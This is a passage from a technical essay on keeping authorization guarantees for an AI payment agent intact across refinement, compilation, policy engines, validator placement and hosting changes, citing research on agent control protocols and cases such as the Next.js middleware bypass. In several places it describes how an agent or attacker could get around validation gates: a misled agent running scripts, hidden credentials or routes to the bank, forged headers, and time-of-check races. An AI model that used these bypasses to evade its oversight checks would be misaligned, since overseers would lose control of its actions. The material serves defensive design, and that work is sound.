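A correct refinement can also remove randomness that a guarantee depends on. The payment rule requires only that each token identifier appear in at most one allow event. A gateway that draws long random numbers without repetition complies, and so does one that counts 1, 2, 3. The random generator could have produced 1, 2, 3 as well, so replacing it with a counter is a correct refinement. But if the identifier is all that an agent must present, an agent that holds token 41 can try 42 and release someone else's payment. Clarkson and Schneider mention that modelers use free choice to represent unknown probabilities. In a refinement proof, free choice lets the implementer pick any option, including a predictable one. A specification that relies on randomness therefore has to state how unpredictable the identifier must be.

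For availability, Clarkson and Schneider contrast a guarantee that every request eventually gets a response, which is a trace property, with a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which is not. Suppose a specification allows ten runs, nine lasting 0.5 seconds and one lasting 5 seconds. The mean is 0.95 seconds, within a limit of one second. An implementation that always produces the slow run does only what the specification allows, but its mean is 5 seconds. A limit on each individual run would survive refinement, but setting it at one second would also forbid the rare slow run that the company was willing to accept.

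People can lose the ability to revoke an approval in the same way. The payment rule limits what may happen after a revocation, but it doesn't require that anyone be able to revoke. A system built without a revoke button never produces a revoke event, so it satisfies the revocation clause in every run. This fault differs from a mapping that hides revocations, because here no revocations occur. The specification should treat revocation as an input that every implementation must accept in every state. McLean says that security research usually makes a general assumption of this kind, called input totality.

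### When attackers work below the level of the proof

Engineers often prove a program correct in its source language, but the machine code that runs may lack some of that language's protections. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a library that encrypts web traffic, with a proof that no sequence of calls to it can reveal the server's private key. A web server links the library with millions of lines of older C code. An attacker who exploits a memory error in that code can read the key directly from memory without calling the library.

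The payment tool with signed tokens has the same weakness if it shares a process with a plug-in that reads invoices. The source language may let the plug-in reach the table of used tokens only through the tool's functions. But once both are machine code in the same memory, a hostile plug-in can delete a token's entry from the table and redeem that token again.

The usual standard of compiler correctness does not exclude this attack. Abate and colleagues show that it amounts to preserving the trace properties of complete programs, with no hostile code attached. They propose stronger standards based on robust preservation. A program robustly satisfies a property if the property holds whatever other code someone links with it. Let $\mathrm{Tr}(A, Q)$ be the set of traces that a program $Q$ can produce when someone links it with other code $A$, and let $Q'$ be the compiled version of $Q$. For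 every program $Q$ and every safety property $\pi$, the robust standard requires

$$\text{if } \bigcup_{A\ \text{in source code}} \mathrm{Tr}(A, Q) \subseteq \pi, \quad\text{then } \bigcup_{A\ \text{in machine code}} \mathrm{Tr}(A, Q') \subseteq \pi.$$

Each union covers all the code that an attacker could write in that language. If no source-level plug-in can make the tool pay twice, then machine-level plug-ins must not be able to either. Equivalently, for every machine-level attack, some source-level attacker must be able to produce the same opening part, up to the point where the damage is done, so the source-level proof already covers the attack.

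The standard does not specify how to achieve this. The compiler can add checks, the linker can reject suspicious code, or the operating system can give the plug-in its own memory.

Robust preservation of safety still allows the plug-in to read the tool's private data, because a single trace in which an attacker uses a secret could also have come from a lucky guess in the source language. This is a serious gap for the payment tool, since a plug-in that reads the bank credential can pay without the tool. The company therefore also needs to protect confidentiality, which Abate and colleagues do by robustly preserving hyperproperties, which demands more of the compiler. A compiler that preserved every hyperproperty could not remove any traces, so it could not even replace a scheduler that chooses freely with one that follows a fixed order. Abate and colleagues prove that their strongest standard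 is achievable, but only for a translation between two simple languages.

### Correct compilers that remove protections

A compiler can also remove a protection without any hostile code nearby. Suppose the approval service loads its signing key, signs a token and then overwrites the key with zeros so a later memory dump cannot expose it. Because the program never reads the key again, the compiler deletes the overwrite as wasted work. The service still produces the same tokens from the same requests.

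*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) discusses this optimization, called dead store elimination. Researchers had formally proved it correct, and the widely used compiler GCC performs it by default when optimization is on. The paper attributes the gap between correctness and security to the model behind such proofs, which covers the state of the program but not that of the machine. In the model, a function's local variables are gone once it returns, but in a real computer their bytes stay in memory until something overwrites them. Correctness always depends on what an observer can see, and these proofs assume an observer who cannot see leftover memory.

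A program may also load a secret only after checking that it has the right privileges, and the compiler may rearrange it to load the secret first and clear it if the check fails. A programmer may give two branches the same amount of arithmetic so that their timing reveals nothing, and the compiler may then simplify one of them.

Their example of a deleted overflow check is more debatable. The C language standard does not define what happens when a signed integer grows too large, so a compiler may assume it never happens and remove a check for it. The source code never guaranteed what the programmer thought it did. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that compiler developers expect users to know the language's assumptions, while users may wrongly believe that their code is secure.

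Deng and Namjoshi (2016) prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether removing dead stores has introduced a new leak, although checking that the removal is correct takes only polynomial time. They offer a cautious version of the optimization that removes fewer stores and is provably secure. They also show that for several other transformations, security follows from correctness.

Programmers can use SecureZeroMemory, a function in Microsoft's libraries, to erase data in a way that survives optimization. C's "volatile" keyword is meant to stop the compiler from optimizing away certain memory accesses, but D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers misuse it and that compilers have implemented it wrongly. Programmers can also turn off all optimization, but this can make a program about five times slower.

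Protection against timing attacks is still patchy. *Breaking Bad* (2024) examined cryptographic libraries written to take the same time whatever the secret. It found that compilers introduced timing leaks on every processor architecture, compiler version and optimization level tested. Some compilers had added early exits from loops, the same fault as in the gateway that stops at the first wrong character. The study covered eight libraries in 44,604 experiments, according to *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), slides by the security company Trail of Bits. Some compilers do guarantee constant timing, but *Breaking Bad* describes them as specialized and behind general-purpose compilers in features, performance and supported processors.

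Trail of Bits has proposed an addition to LLVM, the software on which the Clang compiler is built, that lets a programmer request a choice between two values that the compiler must not turn into a branch (*Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code*, 2025). It addresses only leaks caused by branching. The addition was still under review in December 2025, and Alexandre was revising part of it in May 2026 (*Native ct.select support for ARM64*, 2026).

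A verified compiler such as CompCert, which compiles C and has a machine-checked proof, can preserve the payment rule when it translates a complete program from source code to machine code. The proof does not guarantee that erased keys stay erased, so an engineer who relies on erasure has to inspect the machine code again after changing the compiler or its settings.

### Which guarantees to check again

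The table assumes that the engineer has already proved that the new implementation refines the specification.

| Guarantee | Status after the change | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Binding, expiry, single use, and revocation within $D$ | Preserved by refinement | Each concerns single traces. |
| A maximum response time in every run | Preserved by refinement | It concerns single traces, which must include the responses and their times. |
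| Every approved invoice is eventually paid | Preserved under an extra condition | The refinement proof must cover liveness. |
| Payments with the same public details look the same to outsiders | Preserved under an extra condition | The traces must include everything outsiders can observe. |
| A clerk can revoke an approval at any time | Preserved under an extra condition | Every implementation must accept revocation in every state. |
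| The payment rule holds despite hostile code in the same process | Preserved under an extra condition | The compiler and system must robustly preserve safety, and also confidentiality if the process holds a key or credential. |
| Outsiders cannot infer a secret because several outputs are possible | To be re-established | The implementation may drop the traces that hid the secret. |
| Nobody can predict a token identifier | To be re-established | A free choice in the specification permits a predictable one. |
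| The mean response time stays below a limit | To be re-established | The implementation may keep only the slow runs. |
| Response times do not depend on a secret | To be re-established | New code or a new compiler can change the timing. |
| Keys do not remain in memory after use | To be re-established | Ordinary correctness proofs do not model leftover memory. |

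## Designs that separate the sequence from its implementation

For decades, engineers have specified what a safety system in a car or industrial plant must do before choosing its parts. In access control, they have assigned the decision and the action to different components. Several 2026 designs for AI agents draw on these practices, and some come with proofs.

### Safety functions before equipment

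IEC 61508, first published in 1998, is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from machinery and industrial plants. Engineers who follow it study the hazards, specify safety functions that reduce the risk, and only then allocate each function to equipment. The specification doesn't refer to a particular technology because nobody has chosen one at that stage.

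Suppose a tank can burst at 10 bar. The requirement "stop the inflow when the pressure reaches 8 bar" allows any sensor, controller and valve that do this, but it excludes using a relief valve to let gas out instead. The requirement "keep the pressure below 10 bar" allows both solutions. The wording therefore determines which later changes count as changes of implementation. "Every payment needs a signed web token" is too restrictive in the same way as the first requirement, because an engineer who replaces the tokens with database rows has to change the requirement itself.

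IEC 61508 also requires a statement of how reliably each function must work, using four safety integrity levels. For a function needed at most once a year, level 2 requires an average probability of failure on demand below 1 in 100, and level 3 requires one below 1 in 1,000. Suppose the sensor fails on 0.2% of demands, the controller on 0.05% and the valve on 0.5%. The total is about 0.75%, which is within level 2. A cheaper valve that closes just as fast but fails on 0.9% of demands brings the total to 1.15%. The function is unchanged, but the system no longer meets level 2. The payment rule, by contrast, forbids every unapproved payment without stating how often the mechanism behind it may fail.

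ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts this approach to road vehicles with two separate documents. The functional safety concept describes safety behaviour independently of its implementation, and the technical safety concept describes how the vehicle's systems will produce that behaviour. For a van with a powered sliding door that must not open above 15 km/h, the functional concept might require the van to determine its speed and block the door motor when the speed is above 15 km/h or unknown. The technical concept would then specify which control unit measures the speed, how often it sends the value, and how the door unit recognises a lost or corrupted message.

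The functional concept includes some design decisions. Engineers assign its requirements to parts of an outline architecture, so they already know that one part measures speed and another controls the door, but not yet what electronics each part contains. Similarly, a safety sequence for payments assumes that somebody validates and somebody pays, but leaves open whether these are two programs on one server or two companies.

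Some requirements depend on how parts relate to each other. ISO 26262 lets engineers share a demanding requirement between redundant elements and develop each to a lower safety integrity level, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. If the van determines its speed in two control units and a later model puts both on one power supply, the functional requirements are unchanged, but one electrical fault can disable both measurements. A company that requires two validators to agree on each payment would similarly lose independence between them if it moved both onto a single copy of the supplier list.

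ISO 26262 has a procedure for parts that suppliers develop without knowing the vehicle. The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker must check that they hold. If one doesn't, someone has to change the part or the vehicle and analyse the effects. IEC 61508 similarly requires engineers who make a modification to return to the stage of work it affects. Under both standards, engineers must recheck the conditions of a safety argument before applying it to new equipment.

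### The component that answers and the component that acts

Access control separates the decision from its enforcement. In XACML, a standard from the industry body OASIS (version 3.0, 2013), a policy enforcement point sits in front of the protected resource and sends access requests to a policy decision point. The decision point checks each request against the policies and returns a decision, which the enforcement point carries out. A company can move the decision point to another server or buy it from another vendor without changing the enforcement point, as long as the same requests get the same decisions.

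An XACML decision point can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (the evaluation failed). XACML allows several kinds of enforcement point, which treat the last two answers differently. A deny-biased enforcement point allows access only on Permit, while a permit-biased one refuses only on Deny. If a payment request lacks a field and the decision point returns Indeterminate, the deny-biased enforcement point refuses the payment and the permit-biased one sends it, although the policy, request and answer are the same. Whether the system fails closed therefore depends on both the decision point and the enforcement point, and nobody can confirm it by reading the policy alone.

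Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose decision engine that can run as a separate service or inside an application. The application sends it structured data and receives structured data back, so the application and the policy must give each answer the same meaning. If no rule defines the requested answer and the policy's author set no default, the engine returns no answer rather than "false". An application that refuses payment only when it receives "false" would then make the payment.

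Cedar, which Amazon developed and tests against a formal model, has a narrower language. Each request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context. Cedar denies requests by default, and a policy that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. But if a policy produces an error during evaluation, Cedar reports the error and leaves that policy out of the decision. If that policy forbids payments to suspended suppliers, a broader policy can then permit them. Cedar can catch most such errors by checking policies against a schema before they go into service, so an engineer who skips this check weakens the default even if the policies stay the same.

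A decision point also evaluates a request at one moment, while the payment happens later. Wu compared Cedar with six requirements for what happens between decision and action, such as a life cycle for approvals and single-use redemption. Cedar's own design covered none of them. Two could be added by a convention in the surrounding software, three needed another component, and Cedar's documented design did not establish the remaining one. Wu stresses that this is not a judgment of Cedar's quality, since it was built for a different purpose. But a company that has separated decision from enforcement still has to specify what happens between them.

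### A process that agents cannot skip

The language that Prifti and colleagues propose covers this gap for software development. A process in the language, which they call a protocol, is a tuple

$$\mathcal{P} = \langle M^*, V^*, D, C^* \rangle$$

of modes, validators, a disagreement policy and constraints, where the asterisk means "any number of". A mode is a stage of work with its own roles and tools. In their main example, the producer mode can edit code but not merge it into the product, and the reviewer mode can merge but not edit. The disagreement policy is the voting rule that turns several verdicts into a decision.

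Each validator declares whether it runs before execution, after execution or at a change of mode. The choice depends on whether the action can be undone. A validator that runs after an agent edits code can still reject the edit before anyone merges it, but a bank payment must be validated before execution to protect the money.

Two rules connect the verdicts to the action. Let $t$ be a task, $R$ the validators' results and $\tau$ a token. In each rule, the statement below the line may happen only if everything above it holds:

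$$
\frac{\mathrm{policy}(D,R)=\text{proceed}}{\text{issue } \tau=\langle \text{new id},\ t,\ \mathrm{sign}(R),\ \text{time}\rangle}
\qquad
\frac{\tau \text{ names } t \quad\ \tau \text{ is valid} \quad\ \text{dispatch} \in \text{tools of the mode}}{\text{execute } t}
$$

If the policy returns anything other than "proceed", no token exists and trying to dispatch the task produces an error. When the results contain only warnings, the engine that runs the protocol can start a subtask to repair the problem and then validate the task again. After a blocker, or once the task has used up its permitted repairs, the engine stops and waits for a person, and no rule lets a refused task go ahead anyway.

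Prifti and colleagues require five invariants, properties that must hold throughout:

| Invariant | Requirement | How their software provides it |
|---|---|---|
| INV1, token integrity | Agents cannot forge tokens, and the validators' signatures verify. | Tokens carry a keyed signature, and agents do not have the key. |
| INV2, capability boundary | A role can call only the tools of the current mode. | Two servers expose separate sets of tools. |
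| INV3, blockers | No token exists for results that contain a blocker. | The rule for issuing tokens excludes it. |
| INV4, audit | Every validation, dispatch and change of mode has a log entry. | The engine writes a log in which each entry contains a hash of the previous one. |
| INV5, resumption | A resumed session keeps earlier decisions and does not repeat completed tasks. | The software saves checkpoints to files. |

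By their Theorem 4.4, every trace of the engine satisfies invariants INV1 to INV4 if no two modes share a tool, role names are unique and every dispatch has at least one validator. The engine must also stay in one mode throughout a run, so that only a person can change the mode. The result depends on the same three assumptions as before: only validators can sign; agents can reach only the tools of the current mode, a restriction the infrastructure enforces below the level of the agent; and every operation goes through the engine, which logs each one, including a person's change of mode.

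The result extends to any number of sequential or nested work loops. The theorem does not cover INV5 because INV5 compares separate runs.

The theorem covers only the engine's traces, and payments made by another route never appear in them. Prifti and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and write that enforcement is structural "exactly down to the infrastructure that implements it".

The specification leaves the form of the token open by design. INV1 requires tokens that agents cannot forge, and a single process, a distributed system and a service shared by several customers may each achieve that differently. This makes the specification portable, but the proof does not help engineers choose a format. In the machine-checked version, a token for results with a blocker cannot be constructed. That is a property of the mathematical model, and an engineer still has to show that it is true of the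 bytes a new format produces.

The invariants are also weaker than the payment rule in two ways. First, none of them requires that a token be used only once. The description of the language limits each token to one dispatch, and the researchers' software enforces this, but the dispatch rule requires only a "valid" token, without defining "valid". Second, a token identifies a task rather than a complete action, so the binding is only as exact as the task's description.

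A validator that approves everything satisfies the requirement that every dispatch have a validator. Prifti and colleagues supply four processes that run on the same unmodified engine, and the one for fixing software faults has such a validator before execution. They included it to meet the requirement and put the real check after execution. This is reasonable for code that nobody has merged yet, but the same protocol used for payments would approve every invoice and still satisfy the theorem.

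They also ran an experiment showing that a test of results can reveal little about such a guarantee. They gave a coding agent 191 real software faults from a public benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, and varied how they supplied the same fault-fixing method. The agent solved 49.7% without the method and 49.2% with the method written into its instructions. When a separate validator checked each attempt and sent bad ones back, the agent solved 59.7%. When the full engine ran the same loop with tokens and a log, it solved 60.7%, but chance easily explains the difference between the two loops ($p = 0.90$). The engine ran in an advisory setting, where a violation led to another attempt and never stopped the run.

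The plain loop and the engine therefore had similar benchmark results, although only the engine is designed to prevent the agent from skipping validation. If a company replaces one with the other and sees the same success rate, it still can't tell whether the new implementation preserves its safety sequence.

### The contract and the grant

Wu and three co-authors, all at Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, propose a standard called EBL-Core. It defines stages by their responsibilities and doesn't prescribe how servers are arranged, so a company can run several stages in one service or spread them over several organisations.

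EBL-Core separates the record of a decision from the authority to act on it. The record, called an Execution Release Contract, contains fingerprints of the exact action, the evidence and the surrounding facts, as well as the policy versions, the decision, the reasoning behind it and a period of validity. An Execution Grant carries the authority, and an issuer can create one only from a verified contract whose decision is ALLOW. An auditor can therefore hold a copy of the contract without being able to release a payment. A refusal can also have a contract, which lets others check the refusal but never leads to a grant. Companies may combine the contract and the grant in one credential, but then every copy kept for auditors is a copy of a credential that can release a payment.

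Two layers of policy govern the decision. A root policy $K$ sets limits that an operational policy $P$ can tighten but not loosen. If $\mathrm{Allow}(K,P)$ is the set of actions that both accept, then

$$\mathrm{Allow}(K,P) \subseteq \mathrm{Allow}(K,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty operational policy. Whatever the operational policy becomes, it cannot permit an action that the root policy forbids. As with refinement, the argument is only about subsets, and it has a condition of its own: the operational policy must have no means of altering the root policy's rules or its demands for evidence.

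Wu follows a transfer of USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, through the whole sequence. A treasury department authorises an agent to send up to 10,000 to one approved recipient, and the agent proposes sending exactly 7,500, with a fee of at most 25. The root policy allows up to 10,000 and requires evidence that the recipient is on an approved list and that the balance is sufficient. The operational policy allows up to 9,000 and requires evidence that enough people approved the transfer. All the evidence is valid, so the system produces a contract, and the issuer creates a grant in the state ISSUED.

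At redemption, the system checks the contract again. The action, policy versions, evidence and surrounding facts must match those in the contract, the period of validity must still be running, and the grant must still be ISSUED. If $s$ is the state of the accounts and $\Delta(s,x)$ their state after the transfer $x$, a successful redemption is the single step

$$\langle \text{ISSUED},\ s \rangle \longrightarrow \langle \text{CONSUMED},\ \Delta(s,x) \rangle.$$

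Redeeming a grant changes its state and moves the money at one logical instant. An unused grant can instead become EXPIRED or REVOKED, and all three states are final. If a revocation and a redemption arrive together, whichever takes effect first decides the outcome.

Because the policy versions must match, an existing grant stops working when the company lowers its payment limit, which the simple payment rule did not ensure. Requiring the surrounding facts to match is more troublesome, since in the example they include the account's balance and the ledger version. Taken literally, this means any other payment from the account changes both and invalidates every outstanding grant. A busy account would constantly need fresh decisions unless the company keeps such details out of the recorded facts and checks them another way.

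The authors wrote a small Python implementation and tested it on this kind of transfer. Its decisions were correct on all 34 static test vectors, which are fixed inputs with known answers. It also passed 15 checks in which they altered contracts, let grants expire or tried to use them twice. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem the same grant, and exactly one succeeded and produced one effect. In another 100 trials, they ran a revocation and a redemption concurrently, and no effect occurred when the revocation came first.

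The test of simultaneous redemptions is weaker than the numbers make it look. The grants were in the memory of one program, a lock let only one request through at a time, and the "payment" was a test effect inside the same program. The result shows that the rules can be carried out as written, but not that they can be carried out when the list of grants is in a company's database and the money is at a bank.

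A separate verifier recomputed the decisions without calling the program that had made them. During development, the two programs classified a request with an empty target differently, and the authors corrected the discrepancy. Both programs use the same code to convert data to canonical form and compute fingerprints, so both could miss an error in that code. The authors therefore do not present them as independent implementations and leave building such implementations to future work.

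Besides complete mediation and a faithful effector, Wu lists several other things that EBL-Core does not establish:

- that the structured request reflects what the person wanted;
- that the evidence is true;
- that the root policy is correct or complete;
- that keys and trusted components are uncompromised;
- that the action has the intended result in the outside world.

The published tests cannot answer the questions about paths, keys and effectors because they run against the authors' interface, not the company's bank connection.

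### Putting a number on the assumptions

Rhodes and Kang, whose system checks a signed record of each run, put their assumptions into the theorem itself. They consider an attacker who tries to produce a record that passes every check although the run broke one of the guarantees. The probability of success is at most

$$\text{(chance of breaking a signature or hash)} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{tc}} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{dep}} + \epsilon_{\mathrm{clock}}.$$

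Here $\epsilon_{\mathrm{tc}}$ is the probability that an effect is missing from the record, $\epsilon_{\mathrm{dep}}$ the probability that a step used an undeclared input, and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{clock}}$ the probability that the recorder's clock ran backwards. Better cryptography reduces only the first term of the bound. If there is a 1% chance that some forgotten service account can still make payments, the bound is at least 1% whatever the signature scheme. The formula resembles the failure calculation for the tank, but Rhodes and Kang give no values for the three probabilities, and a company would find these much harder to estimate than the failure rate of a valve.

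They also tested a prototype on a single machine. In 10,000 trials of each type of attack, it rejected every record they had altered and every record in which an action had bypassed the gateway. They point out that the design guarantees these rejections, and that the tests confirm the mechanism works but don't establish that it is secure.

Rhodes and Kang's theorem covers one logical gateway, meaning a single authoritative decision for each action. A company that installs several gateways, so that payments continue when one fails, needs a protocol to make them agree and further assumptions about that protocol. Rhodes and Kang leave this case to future work. Adding gateways for reliability can therefore take a system outside the proof, even if every gateway runs the same correct code.

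### When the permissions change

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) studies a different kind of change, a revision to the permissions while the enforcement software stays the same. Its language handles permissions that calls use up, and a core written in Lean checks every call.

They show with a small example how a more generous permission can break a task. Suppose that an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and that the system uses the first permission on its list that fits:

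1. one deletion of B
2. one deletion of A

An agent whose task is legitimately to delete files A and B has a list of two single-use permissions, the first for B and the second for A. It can delete A and then B. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves only the one for A. The agent then can't delete B, but it can delete A a second time, which was impossible before.

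Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues therefore separate safety, which means that forbidden effects stay impossible, from preservation, which means that every sequence of calls that used to work still works. To prove preservation, they relate the old usage counters to the new ones and show that whenever the old permissions accept a call, the new ones accept it too and the counters stay related. A refinement mapping uses similar step-by-step reasoning in the opposite direction, to show that a new system does nothing the old specification forbids.

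Proving that a revision preserves every old sequence doesn't prove that it permits no new ones. In one of the researchers' applications, an agent may send a report once. Raising that quota to two preserves every old sequence but also permits a second sending. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test their checks, which certified all 21 that preserved the old tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. The checks also certified a real quota increase from an open-source application. Because the researchers wrote the 51 cases themselves, the perfect score doesn't show how often the checks would succeed on revisions companies make in practice.

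Their proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time and that outside services give the same results under both sets of permissions. The proofs also depend on the correctness of the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core. That code restricts the agent to its permitted interface by relying on object identity within one process, which the researchers note does not isolate arbitrary Python code. If a developer later lets the agent run its own scripts in that process, the verified core remains correct, but the agent may be able to bypass it.

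### Discharging the assumptions again

The proofs for agents have a common form. Let $i$ be an implementation, $\mathrm{Tr}(i)$ its traces, $P$ the guarantee and $A$ the assumptions. The theorem is

$$\text{for every } i:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Tr}(i) \subseteq P.$$

The theorem is an implication that holds for every implementation, so nobody has to prove it again when a server or token format changes. But its premise, $A(i)$, is about one particular system, so an engineer who replaces $i$ with $i'$ has to establish $A(i')$. A proof of $A(i)$ may help very little with that.

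This makes the list of assumptions as important as the specification, and a company should manage it just as carefully. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* sets a useful example. It states eight assumptions, gives each an operational obligation, and treats them as versioned requirements and as inputs to a checking program. A similar list for the 500-euro payment might begin like this:

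| Assumption | Possible evidence | Changes that reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the approval service can create valid tokens. | A list of every account and process that can read the signing key | A new token format, key store or host |
| No payment can avoid the check. | A review of every credential and network route that reaches the bank | A new tool or recovery job, or a validator in a new place |
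| Two requests cannot use one token. | Simultaneous redemptions against the real database | A new database or another copy of the payment service |
| The bank receives exactly what the validators approved. | A comparison of approved records with outgoing bank messages | A new payment tool or bank interface |

With such a list, an engineer can see which evidence a planned change makes out of date and collect only that evidence again. The list is less useful for changes that nobody reports. If an administrator creates another bank credential during an emergency, the assumption that the check cannot be avoided may become false while the list stays the same. Tests at the payment service won't reveal this either because, as Wu notes, testing a boundary with altered inputs cannot rule out hidden effectors or other routes to the same authority. The company has to look for those routes in the installed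 system, starting from the bank account and working outwards to everything that can reach it.

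## Where the validator runs

Where a validator runs affects what lies between it and the bank, and therefore whether its refusal can stop a payment.

### One payment check in five places

Suppose the validator compares the 500-euro payment with the invoice and the supplier's account on file. The company could run it in the agent's own process, in a network gateway between the agent and the payment tool, in the payment tool, or on a separate machine that another component consults. In any of these four places, the check could run alongside the payment instead of before it.

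| Where the check runs | Payments it covers | What it sees | Delay before the payment | Who can tamper with it | If it is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's process | Those the agent makes through the checked function | The agent's request, before any later lookup | Everything between the request and the bank | The agent and any other code in the process | The agent's code determines whether the payment continues |
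| Gateway | Those whose traffic goes through it | The request as it crosses the network | The tool's processing time | Its administrators, and anyone who can imitate its internal signals | Payments stop, if no other route exists |
| Payment tool | All payments through that tool, from any agent | The record the tool is about to send | Very short | The tool's maintainers and other code in its process | The tool and the check usually fail together |
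| Separate machine | Those about which another component asks | The copy that the other component sends | A network trip, then the caller's own delay | Its administrators, though a caller can also ignore its answer | The caller's code determines whether to pay |
| Alongside the payment | Those that also start the check | The request as it stood at the start | None, since the payment may come first | Depends on its location | The payment goes ahead |

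The payment tool is the best place to check the action itself because it holds the record that the bank is about to receive. But the tool has little context and may never receive the email in which the supplier asked for the money, so a validator that looks for fraud in the correspondence can't simply be moved there. A validator in the agent's process can read everything the agent has read, but a misled agent that can run its own scripts may be able to bypass it.

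A gateway covers many agents and tools, but it may parse a request differently from the tool behind it. If a badly formed request gives the amount as both 500 and 5,000 euros, the gateway may check the 500 while the tool pays the 5,000.

Placement also affects what happens when the validator fails. If the validator runs in a gateway that is the only route to the payment tool, a gateway failure stops payments even if nobody wrote a rule for that case. If it runs on a separate machine that fails, the outcome depends on how the calling component handles a missing answer, as with XACML's enforcement points. An engineer who moves the validator from the gateway to its own machine, say to give it more memory, may therefore turn a system that fails closed into one that allows unchecked payments whenever the validator is down.

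### The same website on different hosts

A flaw in Next.js, a framework for building websites, gave the same application code different guarantees on different hosts. Some developers checked whether visitors had logged in using Middleware, code they wrote to run before the server chose and produced a page. Vercel, which develops Next.js and also sells hosting, reported in its *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) that Middleware ran in a separate process from page rendering. If Middleware requested a page from its own application, that request could trigger Middleware again, creating an endless loop. To prevent this, the framework added an internal header, a line of text sent with a web request, to signal that Middleware had already run.

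Any client can add headers to a request, and a self-hosted Next.js server accepted this header from outside. A visitor could therefore use it to make the server treat a request as already checked and return a protected page without a login. The header was in effect a validation token that anyone could write, because the server could not tell whether the header came from itself or from a visitor.

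The engineers had to examine each way of hosting an application separately:

- Sites exported as fixed files had no Middleware, so the flaw could not affect them.
- Applications that companies ran on their own servers, using the framework's standard start command and standalone output, were exposed.
- Vercel's own platform was not exposed, because its routing logic ran in a separate, globally distributed system.
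- Netlify and Cloudflare Workers, two other hosting platforms, had never been exposed, because they had separated routing in the same way.

Vercel described its platform as "incidentally invulnerable". Nobody had separated the routing to protect this header, so presumably nobody would have thought of the header before rejoining the two parts. A company that moved an unpatched application from Vercel to its own servers could have lost its login check without changing a line of code. Its tests on Vercel would have passed because the check did work there.

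Exposure also depended on what the application did after Middleware. Datadog Security Labs' *Understanding CVE-2025-29927* (2025) counts an application as vulnerable only if it relied on Middleware for something critical and did not check again later. This made exposure hard to measure from outside. DIVD (2025), a Dutch group that scans the internet and warns owners of vulnerable systems, started a scan but closed the case because it had no reliable way to recognise exposed sites.

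The researchers Rachid Allam and Yassir Alam reported the flaw, CVE-2025-29927, on 27 February 2025. Their first report covered only old versions of the framework, and Vercel gave it low priority. They extended it to recent versions on 1 March, Vercel's engineers confirmed it on 14 March, and patches for the two newest major versions followed on 17 and 18 March. The patched server validates the header and removes it if validation fails. The flaw became public on 21 March, and Vercel later acknowledged that it should have told Netlify and Cloudflare what it had learned about their platforms.

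Vercel advises developers not to rely on Next.js Middleware as the only protection for a page. In October 2025, Next.js 16 replaced Middleware with a feature called Proxy "to clarify network boundary" (Next.js, 2025). *Renaming Middleware to Proxy*, the Next.js guide to the change, recommends using Proxy only as a last resort.

In Next.js, developers choose which addresses Proxy covers by writing a pattern. Server Functions, which are pieces of server code that a page can call, have no addresses of their own and are reached through the page that uses them. The current reference page, *proxy.js*, warns that if a developer moves such a function to a page outside the pattern, Proxy stops covering it without any error message. It therefore advises checking a user's login and permissions inside each Server Function.

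Further flaws of this kind appeared in 2026. In May Vercel released fixes for 13 advisories, some of them affecting applications that rely on Middleware or Proxy for authorization. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-44575* (2026) describes one case in which a page could also be reached through special addresses used to load parts of it in advance. These addresses did not match the Middleware rule, so the check did not run on them. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45109*, the fix did not take effect for Middleware files in applications built with Turbopack, one of the framework's build tools. In July the developers fixed another bypass, which affected only applications built with Turbopack and configured for exactly one language, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64642* (2026).

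*September 2026 Security Release* (Story, Rahal and Silbermann, 2026) describes a flaw that, on self-hosted sites but not on Vercel, could replace a stored page with content from another address. Another flaw in the same release affected applications built with webpack but not those built with Turbopack. An engineer who lists the assumptions behind a check therefore has to include the host and the build tool, even though neither appears in the application's own code.

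Other gateways have had the same trouble with signals from outside. OAuth2 Proxy checks logins for the applications behind it. Security NEXT's *「OAuth2 Proxy」に認証回避の脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report from August, describes how OAuth2 Proxy, when run behind another proxy with its default configuration, trusted a forwarding header that the client could write. This let unauthenticated visitors reach protected addresses. An earlier fix had left the default configuration vulnerable.

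### The gap between check and use

Even if the validator checks every request, an action can change between the verdict and the moment the action takes effect. Researchers studied this problem closely in tools that supervise system calls, which are requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, called the kernel, to do things such as open a file.

*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes lessons from building Janus, a sandbox that restricts what an application may do. A module in the kernel pauses each sensitive call, a separate program checks it against a policy, and the kernel then carries out or aborts the call. Simple numbers are passed directly to the kernel, but a file name stays in the application's memory until the kernel needs it. If another process shares that memory, it can change the name after Janus has approved it, and the kernel then opens a file that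 Janus never checked.

Janus also kept its own record of the kernel's state, such as which type of network connection each descriptor number referred to. The programmers had overlooked a call that reassigns these numbers, so the record could be wrong and Janus would then approve a connection that its policy forbade. The programmers were experienced with Unix, yet the mistake survived several years and several reviews. The solution was to read this information directly from the kernel. A payment validator with its own copy of the supplier list has the same weakness, and moving the validator to a separate machine usually creates such a copy.

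Refusing a call could also do harm. Many programs start with full privileges and then give them up. Garfinkel found several common programs that didn't check whether the call to drop privileges had worked, so when a sandbox refused it, they carried on with full privileges. Cancelling a standing order in a payment system is a similar request. If the system refuses the cancellation because it can't reach the validator, money keeps going out, so a rule to refuse everything during an outage is too crude.

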